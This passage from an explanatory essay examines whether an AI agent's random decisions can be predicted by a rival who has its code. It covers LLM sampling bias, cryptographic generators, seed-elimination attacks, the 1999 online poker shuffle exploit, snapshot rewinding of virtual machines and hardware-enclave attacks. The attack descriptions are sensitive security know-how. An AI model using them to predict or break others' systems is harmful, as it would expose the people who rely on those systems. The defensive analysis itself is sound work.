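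A November 2025 audit of five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B avoided the problem by setting the temperature to 0, but the services still differed. Two wrapped the user's message in an older template with older hidden instructions. A rival who downloaded the model and typed in the exact question the fund had sent to either of those two would have replayed a different prompt.

Closed models are harder still to replay from outside. In 2026, Foster tested three commercial models whose providers did not disclose the weights or the full sampler settings. A provider that keeps the seeds has what it needs to replay a draw, and so does anyone who breaks into its systems. A rival with an ordinary account can't replay the fund's draw, but it can send the same prompt many times and count the answers. If the model strongly favours one exchange, the rival can guess the fund's likely choice without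 the seed.

### Models asked to flip a coin

The sampler draws the next token from the model's probabilities, which may differ from those in the instructions. If a user asks for a fair coin flip and the model assigns "Heads" a probability of 0.99, the answer will be heads 99% of the time, no matter how good the random numbers are.

In 2023, Aspen Hopkins, Alex Renda and Michael Carbin asked open models for random numbers and found that the results were far from uniform and varied a lot with the wording of the prompt, according to Misaki and Akiba's *String Seed of Thought* (2025). Newer models are also biased. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate a fair coin 50 times each, at a temperature of 1 and without written reasoning. In English, GPT 5.1 gave heads 84% of the time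 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave tails. A fair coin would land heads between 36% and 64% of the time in about 95% of such tests, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

The results also depended on the language of the prompt. GPT 5.1 gave 54% heads in Chinese, which is consistent with a fair coin, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to mostly heads in French. Asked to pick a random integer from −10 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same number every time, and most of the other models favoured 3 and 7, with or without a minus sign. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that people also tend to pick 7 when asked for a random number.

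More capable models do not seem to choose more randomly. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that large models were at least as biased as smaller ones. Zheng and colleagues found that models with higher ratings on a public leaderboard tended to be less random, but they compared only seven models, so this is weak evidence.

In the largest of these tests, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models to draw 1,000 times from each of 15 probability distributions. When each draw was a separate request, ten models failed a standard statistical test for every distribution, and the eleventh passed it for one. For a simple 70/30 choice, eight models missed the target by at least 27 percentage points. A model that always gave the likelier result would miss by 30. The models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 draws in one reply, because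 they could balance later numbers against earlier ones, but the median model still passed for only one distribution. The results for separate requests are the relevant ones for an agent that makes a single decision, because it has no earlier draws to balance against.

The models generally interpret the task correctly, even when their choices don't follow it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini and Qwen3 models reasoned correctly about the target distribution but failed to sample from it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* describes a model that is told a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads. It will repeat that figure correctly if asked, but the probabilities it gives the sampler don't match it. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models worked out the right mixed strategy for a game but did not carry it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 jumped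 from one option to the other when they should have changed the mix gradually.

### Predicting a biased model without its seed

In Foster's task with stated probabilities, GPT-6 Luna chose a named action 84% of the time when the prompt asked for it with probability one half, and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 63% of the time. Both models reasoned before answering. If the fund's prompt told Luna to choose North with probability one half and Luna behaved as it did in this test, a rival who always stood at North would cost the fund $8,400 a day instead of $5,000.

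Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the named action 35% of the time when the prompt listed it first and 67% of the time when the prompt listed it second. The average, 51%, looks fair, but a rival who knows the prompt also knows the order and can guess right about two times in three.

When the probabilities were unequal, reasoning made the choices almost completely predictable. Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely action, and Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. For one open model, Qwen3.8, reasoning raised the average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Raising the temperature made Qwen3.8's immediate answers less extreme, but it didn't make any of the three open models Foster tested match the stated probabilities.

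Showing a model its earlier choices can help it even them out, but can also make its next choice predictable. Foster tested this with runs of ten decisions. At a target of one half, five of the six models chose the named action between 49% and 55% of the time, but they did so by alternating, and switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. A rival who each day chose the exchange the fund had not used the day before would be right at least 80% of the time and would cost the fund $8,000 to $9,900 a day.

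Gemma 4 chose each of the two actions exactly five times in all 48 of its runs, whereas fair coin flips would split evenly in about a quarter of runs. Anyone who had seen nine of the choices in a run could work out the tenth, but an auditor who checked only the totals would have found an even split.

### Having the model write its own random string

Misaki and Akiba proposed String Seed of Thought, a way to get better random choices from the model's own text. They prompt the model to write a random string of characters and then manipulate the string to choose an option with the required probabilities.

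The model chooses its own way to convert the string into a choice, often by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking a remainder. For example, a model that has to choose heads with a probability of 30% might write "k7Qz". The standard codes for these characters are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365, and dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 5. If remainders of 0 to 2 mean heads and 3 to 9 mean tails, the result is tails.

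This works even though the characters are biased, because combining many of them can nearly cancel the bias. Suppose each character has an odd code 60% of the time, independently of the others. A choice based on whether one character's code is odd or even would be 10 percentage points off an even split. If the choice uses the sum of ten characters' codes instead, the error is one half times 0.2 to the power of 10, or about 0.000005 percentage points. In real strings, each character is partly predictable from those before it, but Misaki and Akiba proved that a suitable calculation can still give nearly even results if the string is long enough and no character is too predictable.

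They tested five models on five tasks, from a fair coin to a choice among nine options with unequal probabilities. Each test consisted of 100 choices, repeated ten times. They measured the gap between the target and the actual frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. These are the results for three of the tasks, in thousandths:

| Task and model | Ordinary prompt | String Seed of Thought | Standard pseudorandom generator |
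|---|---|---|---|
| 30/70 choice, DeepSeek-R1 | 69.58 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Nine unequal options, GPT-4o | 290.25 | 34.15 | 13.72 |
| Fair coin, QwQ-32B | 2.43 | 3.39 | 1.85 |

The method reduced the gap in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task, all except QwQ-32B on the fair coin. On the 30/70 choice, DeepSeek-R1 did as well as a standard generator, since the difference between 1.51 and 1.93 is well within what chance would produce. GPT-4o improved greatly on the choice among nine options but was still clearly worse than a standard generator.

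Misaki and Akiba also had a model play rock-paper-scissors in 100-game matches against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The programs, unlike the model, could see all the earlier moves. With String Seed of Thought, the model's average score was close to zero, which is what a player who mixes evenly should expect. It scored lower when the prompt only told it to choose at random, and it lost consistently when it was free to choose in any way. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the method's arithmetic wrong, and the bias returns when a model uses only the first character of its string.

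This is an improvement against a rival who knows only the fund's past orders, or who can only query the same model and count its answers. But it adds no secrecy against a rival who can replay the draw, because the sampler produces the string from the same seed as the rest of the text. A matching replay also produces "k7Qz" and the same answer. Misaki and Akiba had a model write strings at temperature 0, where the sampler adds no randomness, and found that the strings became more complex the longer the model reasoned. Such a string can look random while depending only on the model and the prompt, so a rival could reproduce it without any seed, apart from rounding differences.

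Rounding matters more here than for a one-word answer. If it changes a single character of the string, the sum changes, and a choice between two equal options flips about half the time. On a busy server, a long chain of reasoning followed by a string might keep even a well-equipped rival from predicting the choice, but this protection would end once the operator switched to batch-invariant code.

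Misaki and Akiba also tried putting a fresh random string into the prompt, so that the model only had to convert it into a choice. This too brought the choices closer to the target. To replay the choice, a rival would then need that string as well as the model and the seed.

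## True randomness, pseudorandomness and what each can hide

The fund could get a fresh string for its prompt from a quantum device or from a pseudorandom generator with a secret seed. The fund's losses depend only on whether the rival can know the string in time, not on whether it is physically random. The generator can therefore protect the fund too, even though its output isn't truly random.

| | The rival can't know the bit in time | The rival can know the bit in time |
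|---|---|---|
| Physically random bit | A quantum device produces it after the rival has placed its buyer | A quantum device produced it in the morning, and the rival copied the file at noon |
| Pseudorandom bit | The seed is long, random and secret, and the rival has ordinary computers | The rival has the seed or can work it out |

If the bit is equally likely to select North or South, the fund loses an average of $5,000 a day in both cases in the middle column and $10,000 a day in both cases in the right column. The pseudorandom bit in the middle column is safe only because the rival's computing power is limited. A rival that could try every possible seed would find the right one.

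### What makes a generator cryptographic

Cryptographers have two definitions of a generator that is safe to use in this way, and Budinich and Fortnow state both. Let G be an efficient algorithm that stretches a seed of random bits into a longer sequence of n bits. By the definition known as indistinguishability, G is a cryptographic pseudorandom generator if no efficient test can tell its output from n true coin flips. A test T reads a sequence and answers 1 or 0. For every efficient test, every c > 0 and all large enough n, it must be true that:

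|Pr(T(output of G) = 1) − Pr(T(coin flips) = 1)| < 1/n^c

"Efficient" means that the amount of computing grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Trying every seed isn't efficient, because each extra bit in the seed doubles the work.

The other definition is next-bit unpredictability. Here an efficient algorithm D sees the first i − 1 bits of the output and guesses the next one, yᵢ. It must do hardly better than chance:

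Pr(D(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = yᵢ) ≤ 1/2 + 1/n^c

In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that the two definitions are equivalent. One direction is easy, because an algorithm that predicts the next bit can be used as a test by checking whether it is right more than half the time on a given sequence. For the other direction, suppose a test outputs 1 ten percentage points more often for 1,000 generated bits than for 1,000 coin flips. If the coin flips are replaced with generated bits one at a time, the test's rate of outputting 1 rises by ten points over the 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement raises it by 0.01 points or more. The test can then be used to predict the generated bit at that position correctly slightly more than half the time.

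Both definitions assume that the seed is truly random and that the observer doesn't have it. They also depend on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate, although a large quantum computer could reverse it. Johan Håstad and three colleagues proved in 1999 that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman call the existence of one-way functions the major open problem of cryptography in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015). A proof that they exist would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

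Budinich and Fortnow describe a generator that uses a one-way function to make its next bit hard to predict. It splits the seed into two halves, x and y, and applies a one-way function f to x n times in succession. The function must never give the same result for two different inputs. Each intermediate result yields one output bit, which is 1 if the number of positions where that result and y both have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. For example, 1011 and 0110 share a 1 in only one position, so they yield 1. The generator releases the bits in reverse order, starting with the one from the last result. Even an observer who had y and the latest result would have to run f backwards to get the next bit.

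### Long games and short seeds

Budinich and Fortnow showed that a player with too few random bits loses at matching pennies against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Hubáček and colleagues at first kept the assumption of unlimited computing power and asked which other games need fresh random bits in every round. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can force on that player. If every equilibrium of the one-round game gives the players exactly their minmax payoffs, then n rounds require at least n times as many random bits as one round. If a player uses fewer bits and becomes predictable in some round, the opponent can exploit this once and then play safe for the rest of the game, still earning the minmax payoff, which is all it would have earned anyway.

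All two-player zero-sum games are in this class, including the fund's daily order. In other games the players can get by with very few random bits. Hubáček and colleagues give this example, which adds two actions to matching pennies:

| | Cooperate | Heads | Tails | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −3, 6 | −3, 6 | −3, −3 |
| Heads | 6, −3 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Tails | 6, −3 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −3, −3 |
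| Punish | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −4, −4 |

In a single round, the players flip coins between Heads and Tails and average 0. Over many rounds, they can both cooperate until the last round and flip a coin only then, each threatening to play Punish for the rest of the game if the other deviates. A player who deviates gains 3 in that round, then loses 6 in each later round where both would have cooperated and 3 in the last round, so deviating never leaves the player better off. Each player needs only one coin flip, whether the game lasts ten rounds or a million. A copy-holder could predict every move except the last, but would have no use for the information.

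Punishing also hurts the player who does it, so the threat to punish in this equilibrium may not be credible. Hubáček and colleagues note that a similar equilibrium with credible threats exists if the one-round game has two equilibria and each player's payoff differs between them.

In zero-sum games, a short seed is enough only if the opponent's computing power is limited. Budinich and Fortnow argue this by using the game as a test. Against true coin flips, no program can win more than half the time. If an efficient program could win a particular round 51% of the time against a player who follows a cryptographic generator, anyone could test a sequence by making the program play against it and checking whether it wins that round. The definition of a cryptographic generator rules out such a test, so the program can't exist.

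According to one theorem, efficient players can come very close to equilibrium over n rounds with only n^δ random bits, for any δ above 0, if and only if one-way functions exist. With δ = 0.5, that would be 1,000 bits for a million rounds. But the theorem describes what happens as n grows and doesn't give the seed length that any particular generator needs. Confidence in a given generator with a 256-bit seed comes mostly from years of failed attempts to break it.

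Hubáček and colleagues proved that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient opponent could exploit a short seed in any two-player zero-sum game where neither side has a single action that is always best. The opponent plays its safe mix of actions while it watches, uses a learning algorithm by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum to reconstruct the player's random bits, and then plays the best reply. Their proof guarantees the opponent an advantage in only one round, and they left open how much an efficient opponent could win in total.

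### Finding a seed by elimination

A rival can search for a short seed by elimination, without a learning algorithm or a way to break the generator. Suppose the fund's program computes all its daily draws from one 32-bit seed, which has 2 to the power of 32, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. The rival has a copy of the program but not the seed. Each day the rival runs its copy on the market data to get the probability of North, which is one half. It then computes the number that each possible seed would have produced that day and crosses out the seeds that would have sent the order to the exchange the fund did not use.

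Each order eliminates about half of the remaining wrong seeds. After ten orders, about 4.2 million are left. After 32, about one wrong seed is left alongside the right one, and after 42, the chance that any wrong seed remains is about 1 in 1,000. From then on, the rival can predict every order.

The search takes little computation because the rival needs to run the language model only once a day and reruns only the generator for each seed. A computer that checks 10 million seeds a second would finish the full list in about seven minutes. If each check required running the model for one second, the list would take 136 years.

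The fund would get little warning. With 1,000 seeds left, the rival can guess the order that most of them produce, but it will be right only about 51% of the time because the wrong seeds split almost evenly. About ten orders later, it will be right nearly every time.

Uneven probabilities slow the search, because each order gives away less information. If the program goes North 70% of the time, the rival needs about 36 orders instead of 32. At 97%, it needs about 165.

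A model that reasons in writing before it answers is harder to attack this way, because each draw changes the text that later probabilities depend on. A rival that sees only the final orders would have to rerun the model for every seed. If the rival can also read the text, it can use its copy of the model to compute the probabilities for all the tokens in one pass, as Karvonen and colleagues' verifier does, and then rerun only the generator for each seed. In their test with Llama, a wrong seed still reproduced 76% of the tokens. At that rate, about 80 tokens would be enough to narrow 4.3 billion seeds to one or two. A fund that used the same seed for its orders and for a short public message could therefore reveal its orders.

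A 128-bit seed makes this kind of search impractical. At a trillion seeds a second, trying them all would take about 10 billion billion years. But a long seed doesn't help if someone can predict the generator's outputs without finding the seed. The Mersenne Twister, the default generator in Python's standard library, has an internal state of 19,937 bits, yet anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can compute all the later ones.

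### The online poker shuffle

A seed can also be long but come from a short list of likely values. *How we Learned to Cheat in Online Poker* (Arkin, Hill and colleagues, 1999) describes the best-known case. The online cardroom PlanetPoker used shuffling software whose maker had published the algorithm to show players that the game was fair. Arkin and colleagues, who worked on software security, read the algorithm and found they could work out every card in the deck during a hand.

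A deck of 52 cards has about 2 to the power of 226 possible orders. The shuffling software's generator took a 32-bit seed, so it could produce at most 4.3 billion of them. The software set the seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight, which cut the possibilities to 86.4 million, the number of milliseconds in a day. Arkin and colleagues reduced the number to about 200,000 by synchronizing their clock with the server's.

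The game was Texas Hold'em, in which each player gets two private cards and the dealer then turns up three shared ones, so a player soon knows five cards and their positions in the shuffled deck. There are about 312 million ways to fill five positions from a deck, so a wrong seed almost never matches all five cards. Arkin and colleagues' program searched the 200,000 shuffles, found the one that matched, and displayed the other players' cards and the shared cards still to come in time to bet.

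Publishing the algorithm would have been safe if the generator had been secure and its seed long, random and secret.

### Why passing statistical tests is not enough

Standard statistical tests can't show that the fund's draws are secret. The tests look for patterns such as too many ones or too many repeats, and a cryptographic generator passes them even when the rival has its seed.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) showed in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that the tests can also miss deliberate sabotage. They attacked randomized smoothing, which measures how far someone would have to alter an input, such as a photo, to change a model's answer. The method adds random noise to the input many times and counts how often the model gives the same answer. If the answer rarely changes, the method certifies that small alterations can't change it.

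The result is reliable only if the noise is what the formula assumes. Suppose an input is one unit away from the point where the model's answer changes. With noise of the expected size, the answer stays the same for 84% of the noisy copies, and the formula correctly certifies a distance of 1. If an attacker secretly halves the noise, the answer stays the same for 98% of the copies, and the formula certifies a distance of 2, twice the true distance.

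Dahiya and colleagues built two attacks of this general kind, which assume that the attacker can influence the random number generator. They kept the change to the generator small enough that it still passed NIST's suite of randomness tests at the default settings. They argue that similar attacks would work on other methods that depend on random noise, such as differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics to protect the people in a dataset. The fund faces the same risk if its random numbers come from the vendor of its program or from anyone who can tamper with the program.

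### The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

Because pseudorandom generators depend on unproved assumptions, a mathematical discovery could break one that is in use. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or mention random number generators, so the public does not know whether the weaknesses affect any generator in use.

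Published information suggests that they lie instead in public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret. The companies said the remedy is to move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which replace public-key methods. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to inventory their public-key algorithms, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

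The generators that NIST recommends use different building blocks: hash functions such as SHA-256 and block ciphers such as AES. Cook (2026) argues in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that these are less exposed to mathematical discoveries because they have less mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit and more of what he calls "muddle". This is an informed judgment, not a proof, and he wrote it a week before the joint statement.

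Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the closest published result, a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. The attack doesn't affect any system in use. In late November, Anthropic also published work that weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards without breaking them in practice, but these too are public-key methods.

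A notable exception to this division was Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator NIST once recommended that used elliptic curves, a form of public-key mathematics. In 2007 two researchers pointed out that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a key for predicting its output, and NIST dropped it in 2014. A weakness in public-key cryptography could also expose the fund indirectly. If the fund sent its seed over the internet using an encryption method the rival could break, the rival could read the seed without having to break the generator.

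### Physical sources

Every pseudorandom generator needs a source for its seed. Most modern processors have a small circuit for this purpose, which thermal noise tips towards 0 or 1. The operating system typically mixes the circuit's output with other unpredictable data, such as the exact timing of signals from disks and networks, and uses the result to seed a cryptographic generator.

Raw physical bits are often biased, but software can correct this with von Neumann's method, which takes the bits in pairs, turns 01 into 0 and 10 into 1, and throws away 00 and 11. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, independently of the others, then 01 and 10 each occur 24% of the time, so the resulting bits are fair. The fund needs only one fair bit per trading day, or about 250 a year, which any such source can supply in a fraction of a second.

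A quantum generator uses an event whose result quantum mechanics doesn't determine in advance. One design sends single photons at a half-silvered mirror and records a 0 or a 1 depending on which of two detectors each photon reaches. Physicists disagree about whether the result is fundamentally random. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, hidden facts about the particles determine it. But the theory also implies that nobody can learn enough about those facts to predict the result, so the fund doesn't need to know which side is right.

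A customer who buys quantum-generated random bits cannot tell from the bits themselves whether they are new or were saved by the supplier last year. *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes a way to check. The researchers used a 56-qubit quantum computer over the internet and treated its operator as untrusted. They used a small random seed to generate "challenge" circuits, which are programs for the quantum computer whose output is partly random. The operator had to return the output before an ordinary computer could have simulated the circuit. The researchers later used supercomputers to check a sample of the answers. Good answers that arrived in time must have come from a quantum computer that ran the circuits then, so they must contain fresh randomness.

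They certified 71,313 bits this way. The guarantee covers only certain kinds of cheating and assumes that nobody has a much faster way to simulate the circuits. It also doesn't make the bits secret, since the server produced them and could pass them to the rival. The researchers suggest uses such as lotteries, where several parties who may not trust each other need to know that a number is new.

### Public randomness beacons

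A randomness beacon also produces fresh random numbers without secrecy, publishing them on a fixed schedule. NIST runs one that releases 512 bits every minute. Before each release, only the operator of a well-run beacon might be able to predict the number. Afterwards everyone has it, so NIST warns against using the numbers as secret keys.

Suppose the fund's program uses the first bit of the number released at noon to choose an exchange, then sends its order at 12:01. If the rival has to place its buyer by 11:59, the fund is as safe as if it had flipped a coin. But if the rival can move its buyer between noon and 12:01, it can read the same bit and be at the right exchange every day.

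A beacon does let the fund show others that it chose at random. If the fund announces its rule in advance, its clients or a regulator can look up the beacon's past numbers and check that every order followed the rule. If the fund flipped a coin in secret, they would have to trust its claim that it chose at random.

### The no-cloning theorem

Everything stored in an ordinary computer can be copied, including random bits from a quantum device. But the no-cloning theorem shows that no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state that nobody has measured. The proof uses the overlap between two states, which ranges from 0, for states that a measurement can always tell apart, to 1, for identical states. A copying machine would turn one copy of each state into two, which squares the overlap, but no quantum process that keeps its input isolated can change an overlap. The overlap s must therefore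 equal s², which is true only if s is 0 or 1. A machine could copy states from a set that a measurement can always tell apart, such as ordinary bits, but not states in general.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), used the theorem to ask whether a machine could ever predict a particular person's choices. The machine might have to copy the person's brain in great detail. If some choices depend on unknown quantum states in the brain, the theorem rules out a perfect copy. Aaronson presents this as speculation about physics and biology. The argument would fail if a coarser scan, which the theorem allows, were enough to predict what the person does.

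Aaronson also doesn't think randomness alone would be enough for the kind of freedom he means. A radioactive atom decays at random, but physicists know the odds exactly. He is interested in choices for which nobody could know even the odds, because they depend on quantum states that have gone unmeasured since the early universe. If a person made such choices, even a predictor that only gave probabilities would fail.

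A language model doesn't have this protection, because its weights, its prompt and the state of its generator are all ordinary bits, which can be copied. A designer could attach a quantum device that measures a new photon for each decision. A rival that built an identical device would get independent results, so it would learn the odds but not the draw. Even a perfect copy of a quantum state can give a different result when measured, so hiding the draw doesn't require the no-cloning theorem. The theorem matters only if the fund also wants to hide the odds, and then the fund would need a quantum state that the rival doesn't know.

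## Keeping the key private when the code is known

An agent needs only a private key, not quantum equipment, to hide its random draws from someone who has its code. The key is a secret value that the agent's random choices depend on and that the person with the code can't access. Everything else about the agent can be public.

Suppose a retailer's software agent decides which of a supplier's shipments to inspect. The supplier saves $1,000 by sending shoddy goods if the agent doesn't inspect the shipment, and pays a $3,000 penalty if it does. If the agent inspects with probability p, cheating earns the supplier 1,000(1 − p) − 3,000p on average, which is negative once p is above 25%. The agent inspects 30% of shipments, so a supplier that always cheats loses an average of $200 per shipment. But a supplier that has a copy of the agent and can predict its draws will cheat only on the 70% of shipments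 that won't be inspected, and gain an average of $700 across all shipments.

### A keyed draw

A keyed pseudorandom function takes a key and an input and returns a number that looks random to anyone without the key. One widely used example is HMAC, which programmers build from a hash function such as SHA-256. For each shipment, the agent feeds its key and the shipment number into the function, gets a 256-bit number, and scales it to lie between 0 and 1:

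u = F(key, shipment number) / 2²⁵⁶

The agent inspects a shipment if u is below 0.30. If shipment 4,417 gives u = 0.6182, the agent lets it through. Shipment 4,418 gives an unrelated number, perhaps 0.0935, and the agent inspects it.

The supplier can read the formula and the 0.30 in its copy, and can run the copy with its own keys and see that it inspects about 30% of shipments. But it can't learn from either whether the agent will inspect shipment 4,418. Past inspections don't help either, because nobody knows a feasible way to predict HMAC's next output from earlier ones when the key is long and random.

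The input must never repeat, because the same key and input always produce the same output. If the agent used only the description "one pallet of shoes" as the input, the supplier would learn from the first such pallet what would happen to all the others.

A language model can use this method if it supplies only the probability and ordinary code makes the draw. Foster's models came much closer to their target probabilities when they used a random-number tool, and a keyed function can serve as that tool. The key stays out of the prompt, so someone who copies the model and its prompt doesn't get the key.

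### When the copy includes the key

Many agents run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, distinguish two ways to copy such a machine. A volume snapshot copies its disk, and a full snapshot also copies its active memory. Both copy a key stored in a settings file. If an employee types in the key at start-up and the agent never writes it to disk, only a full snapshot copies it.

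Cloud companies take full snapshots because restoring a program from saved memory is faster than starting it from scratch. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) warns that the saved memory can contain cryptographic secrets. One remedy is to wipe the key from memory before each snapshot and fetch it again afterwards from a separate key service. Another is to keep the key permanently in a separate device that computes the function and returns only the result, so that a snapshot of the agent contains some old results but no key.

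### Why scrambling the code doesn't help

The retailer might instead leave the key in the program and try to hide it through obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its workings are hard to understand. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can obfuscate every program so well that its code reveals nothing more than its outputs do. Cryptographers have since built weaker forms of obfuscation.

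Even perfect obfuscation would fail here, because the supplier doesn't need the key. It can type "4,418" into its copy of the retailer's agent and read "inspect". An obfuscator has to preserve that output, or the agent would stop working for the retailer.

The separate key device has the same weakness if it answers any request that a copy sends. The retailer has to limit who can send requests and when. For example, the device could reject requests about a shipment until the truck has left the supplier's warehouse, when it is too late to change the goods.

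### Rewinding the agent

Someone who controls the agent's machine may be able to preview a draw without reading the key. They save the machine's state, let the agent decide, note its choice, and restore the state. If the agent's randomness comes entirely from the saved state, it will make the same choice again when given the same input.

Ristenpart and Yilek were the first to show that real software fails in this way. In one experiment, they opened a web browser in a virtual machine, took a full snapshot, and started the machine from it twice, visiting a different secure website each time. The browser is supposed to send each site a new random secret, which the browser and the site then use to encrypt their traffic. Firefox sent both sites the same secret in all three trials. It mixed in new randomness only once every 100 mouse events, so a user who moved the mouse enough before visiting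 the second site would have been safe.

A second experiment exposed the signing key of an Apache web server. The server signed with DSA, a method that needs a new random number for each signature. If it signs two different messages with the same number, the signatures give two equations with two unknowns (the random number and the signing key), and anyone can solve them. Ristenpart and Yilek started the server five times from one snapshot and compared all ten pairs of runs. Under the hypervisor VirtualBox, all ten pairs reused the number. Under VMware, between zero and six pairs did, depending on the set-up. Before each connection, Apache added the time, a process number and part of its memory to its random number generator, but all three could be the same after each restart.

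Ristenpart and Yilek proposed a partial defence that they call hedging. The software feeds the random value and the operation's other inputs into HMAC, and uses the result as its randomness. If the random value repeats but the message is different, the result still looks random, so the Apache attack fails. This is almost the same calculation as the agent's keyed draw and has the same limit. A rewound agent that faces shipment 4,418 again has the same random value and input, so it gives the same answer.

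The operating system's own generator was vulnerable too. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found cases in which Linux produced the same bits each time it resumed from a snapshot. Donenfeld (2022), in *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18*, describes the fix, in which the hypervisor notifies Linux that the machine has been cloned and supplies a new identifier, which Linux mixes into its generator. Donenfeld estimates that this cuts the time during which output repeats from five minutes to microseconds.

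The fix doesn't automatically apply to programs that keep their own random number generators, as a language model's sampler often does. The FOSDEM talk *#snapsafety* warns that two clones of such a program can still return identical streams. The fix also relies on an honest hypervisor. It prevents accidents, but a hostile host could send no notice or send the same identifier twice.

### Randomness that arrives after the copy

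The agent can keep a trial run from revealing its decision in advance by drawing fresh random bits from a physical source just before it decides. The trial run then draws its own bits, which are unrelated to those used in the real decision.

However, if the agent uses fresh randomness, someone who can rewind the real agent can keep running it until it gives the answer they want. If the agent skips inspection 70% of the time, the chance that it inspects three times in a row is under 3%, so three attempts will almost always produce at least one skip. A keyed draw resists this because it gives the same answer on every attempt.

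| What the supplier does | Keyed draw from the shipment number | Fresh random bits each time |
|---|---|---|
| Watches a trial run, then lets the real one go ahead | Learns the real answer | Learns only the odds |
| Rewinds the real agent and tries again | Gets the same answer | Can repeat until it gets the answer it wants |

A keyed draw can withstand both attacks if one of its inputs doesn't exist yet when the supplier has to act. The agent could combine its key and the shipment number with the number that a public beacon releases after the truck has left. Before the release, a trial run can't use the right input. Afterwards, every attempt gives the same answer, provided the agent checks the beacon's digital signature to rule out a fake number. The extra input could also be a secret that the retailer gives only to the real run.

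### Enclaves

An agent's owner sometimes has to run it on a computer that belongs to someone they don't trust. A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that the computer's operator can't read it. A program can create a key inside the enclave and keep it there. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that an enclave can also produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted. The agent's owner could check the attestation before sending the enclave a key.

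An enclave still requires trust. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, lists what its users rely on, including AMD, the program's code, and the company that houses the hardware, which must not physically attack it. That company usually also runs the hypervisor, which the design treats as untrustworthy.

TEE_HEE, an AI agent that posted on X, held its own credentials in an enclave. It went live on October 29, 2024, according to Phala's *Truth of AI Agent*. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how TEE_HEE's builders let followers check that no person was writing the posts. The builders gave a program inside an Intel enclave the login to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated itself. It then did the same for the X account and removed any linked phone numbers, apps and open sessions.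 It also created the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The attestation included the account's name and a fingerprint of the software, which anyone could compare with the published code. The program would release the account credentials to its administrator after seven days, and the administrator could switch the machine off at any time.

The enclave protected the passwords, but the language model ran outside it, through a service called OpenRouter. The builders had to trust OpenRouter to run the model faithfully, and the model's text passed through the service before TEE_HEE posted it. An agent with this design could still keep a random choice secret if the model returned only probabilities and the program inside the enclave made the draw.

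Enclaves have the same problem as obfuscation. If the enclave runs the agent on any input its host supplies, the host can enter tomorrow's shipment number and read the answer.

### Attacks on enclaves

Main memory sits outside the processor, so an enclave's data has to travel there encrypted. On the server chips that researchers attacked in 2025, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker who can watch the traffic can't decrypt it directly, but can recognize repeats.

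In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this to steal the key that signs an Intel machine's attestations. They built a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. To sign, the machine's code breaks a secret number into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table, which has 16 entries if the pieces are four bits long. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as the code writes the table, then watches which entries the code reads back. This reveals the secret number piece by piece, and the attacker can compute the signing key from it.

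The equipment cost less than $1,000. With the stolen key, any computer could pass as a genuine enclave, so a retailer might check the attestation, find nothing wrong, and send its own key to the supplier. Chuang and colleagues report that the attack breaks the guarantees of every application that relies on Dstack, the framework that TEE_HEE used. They also attacked BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions, and showed that a dishonest operator could trade ahead of its users without detection, much as the rival trades ahead of the fund.

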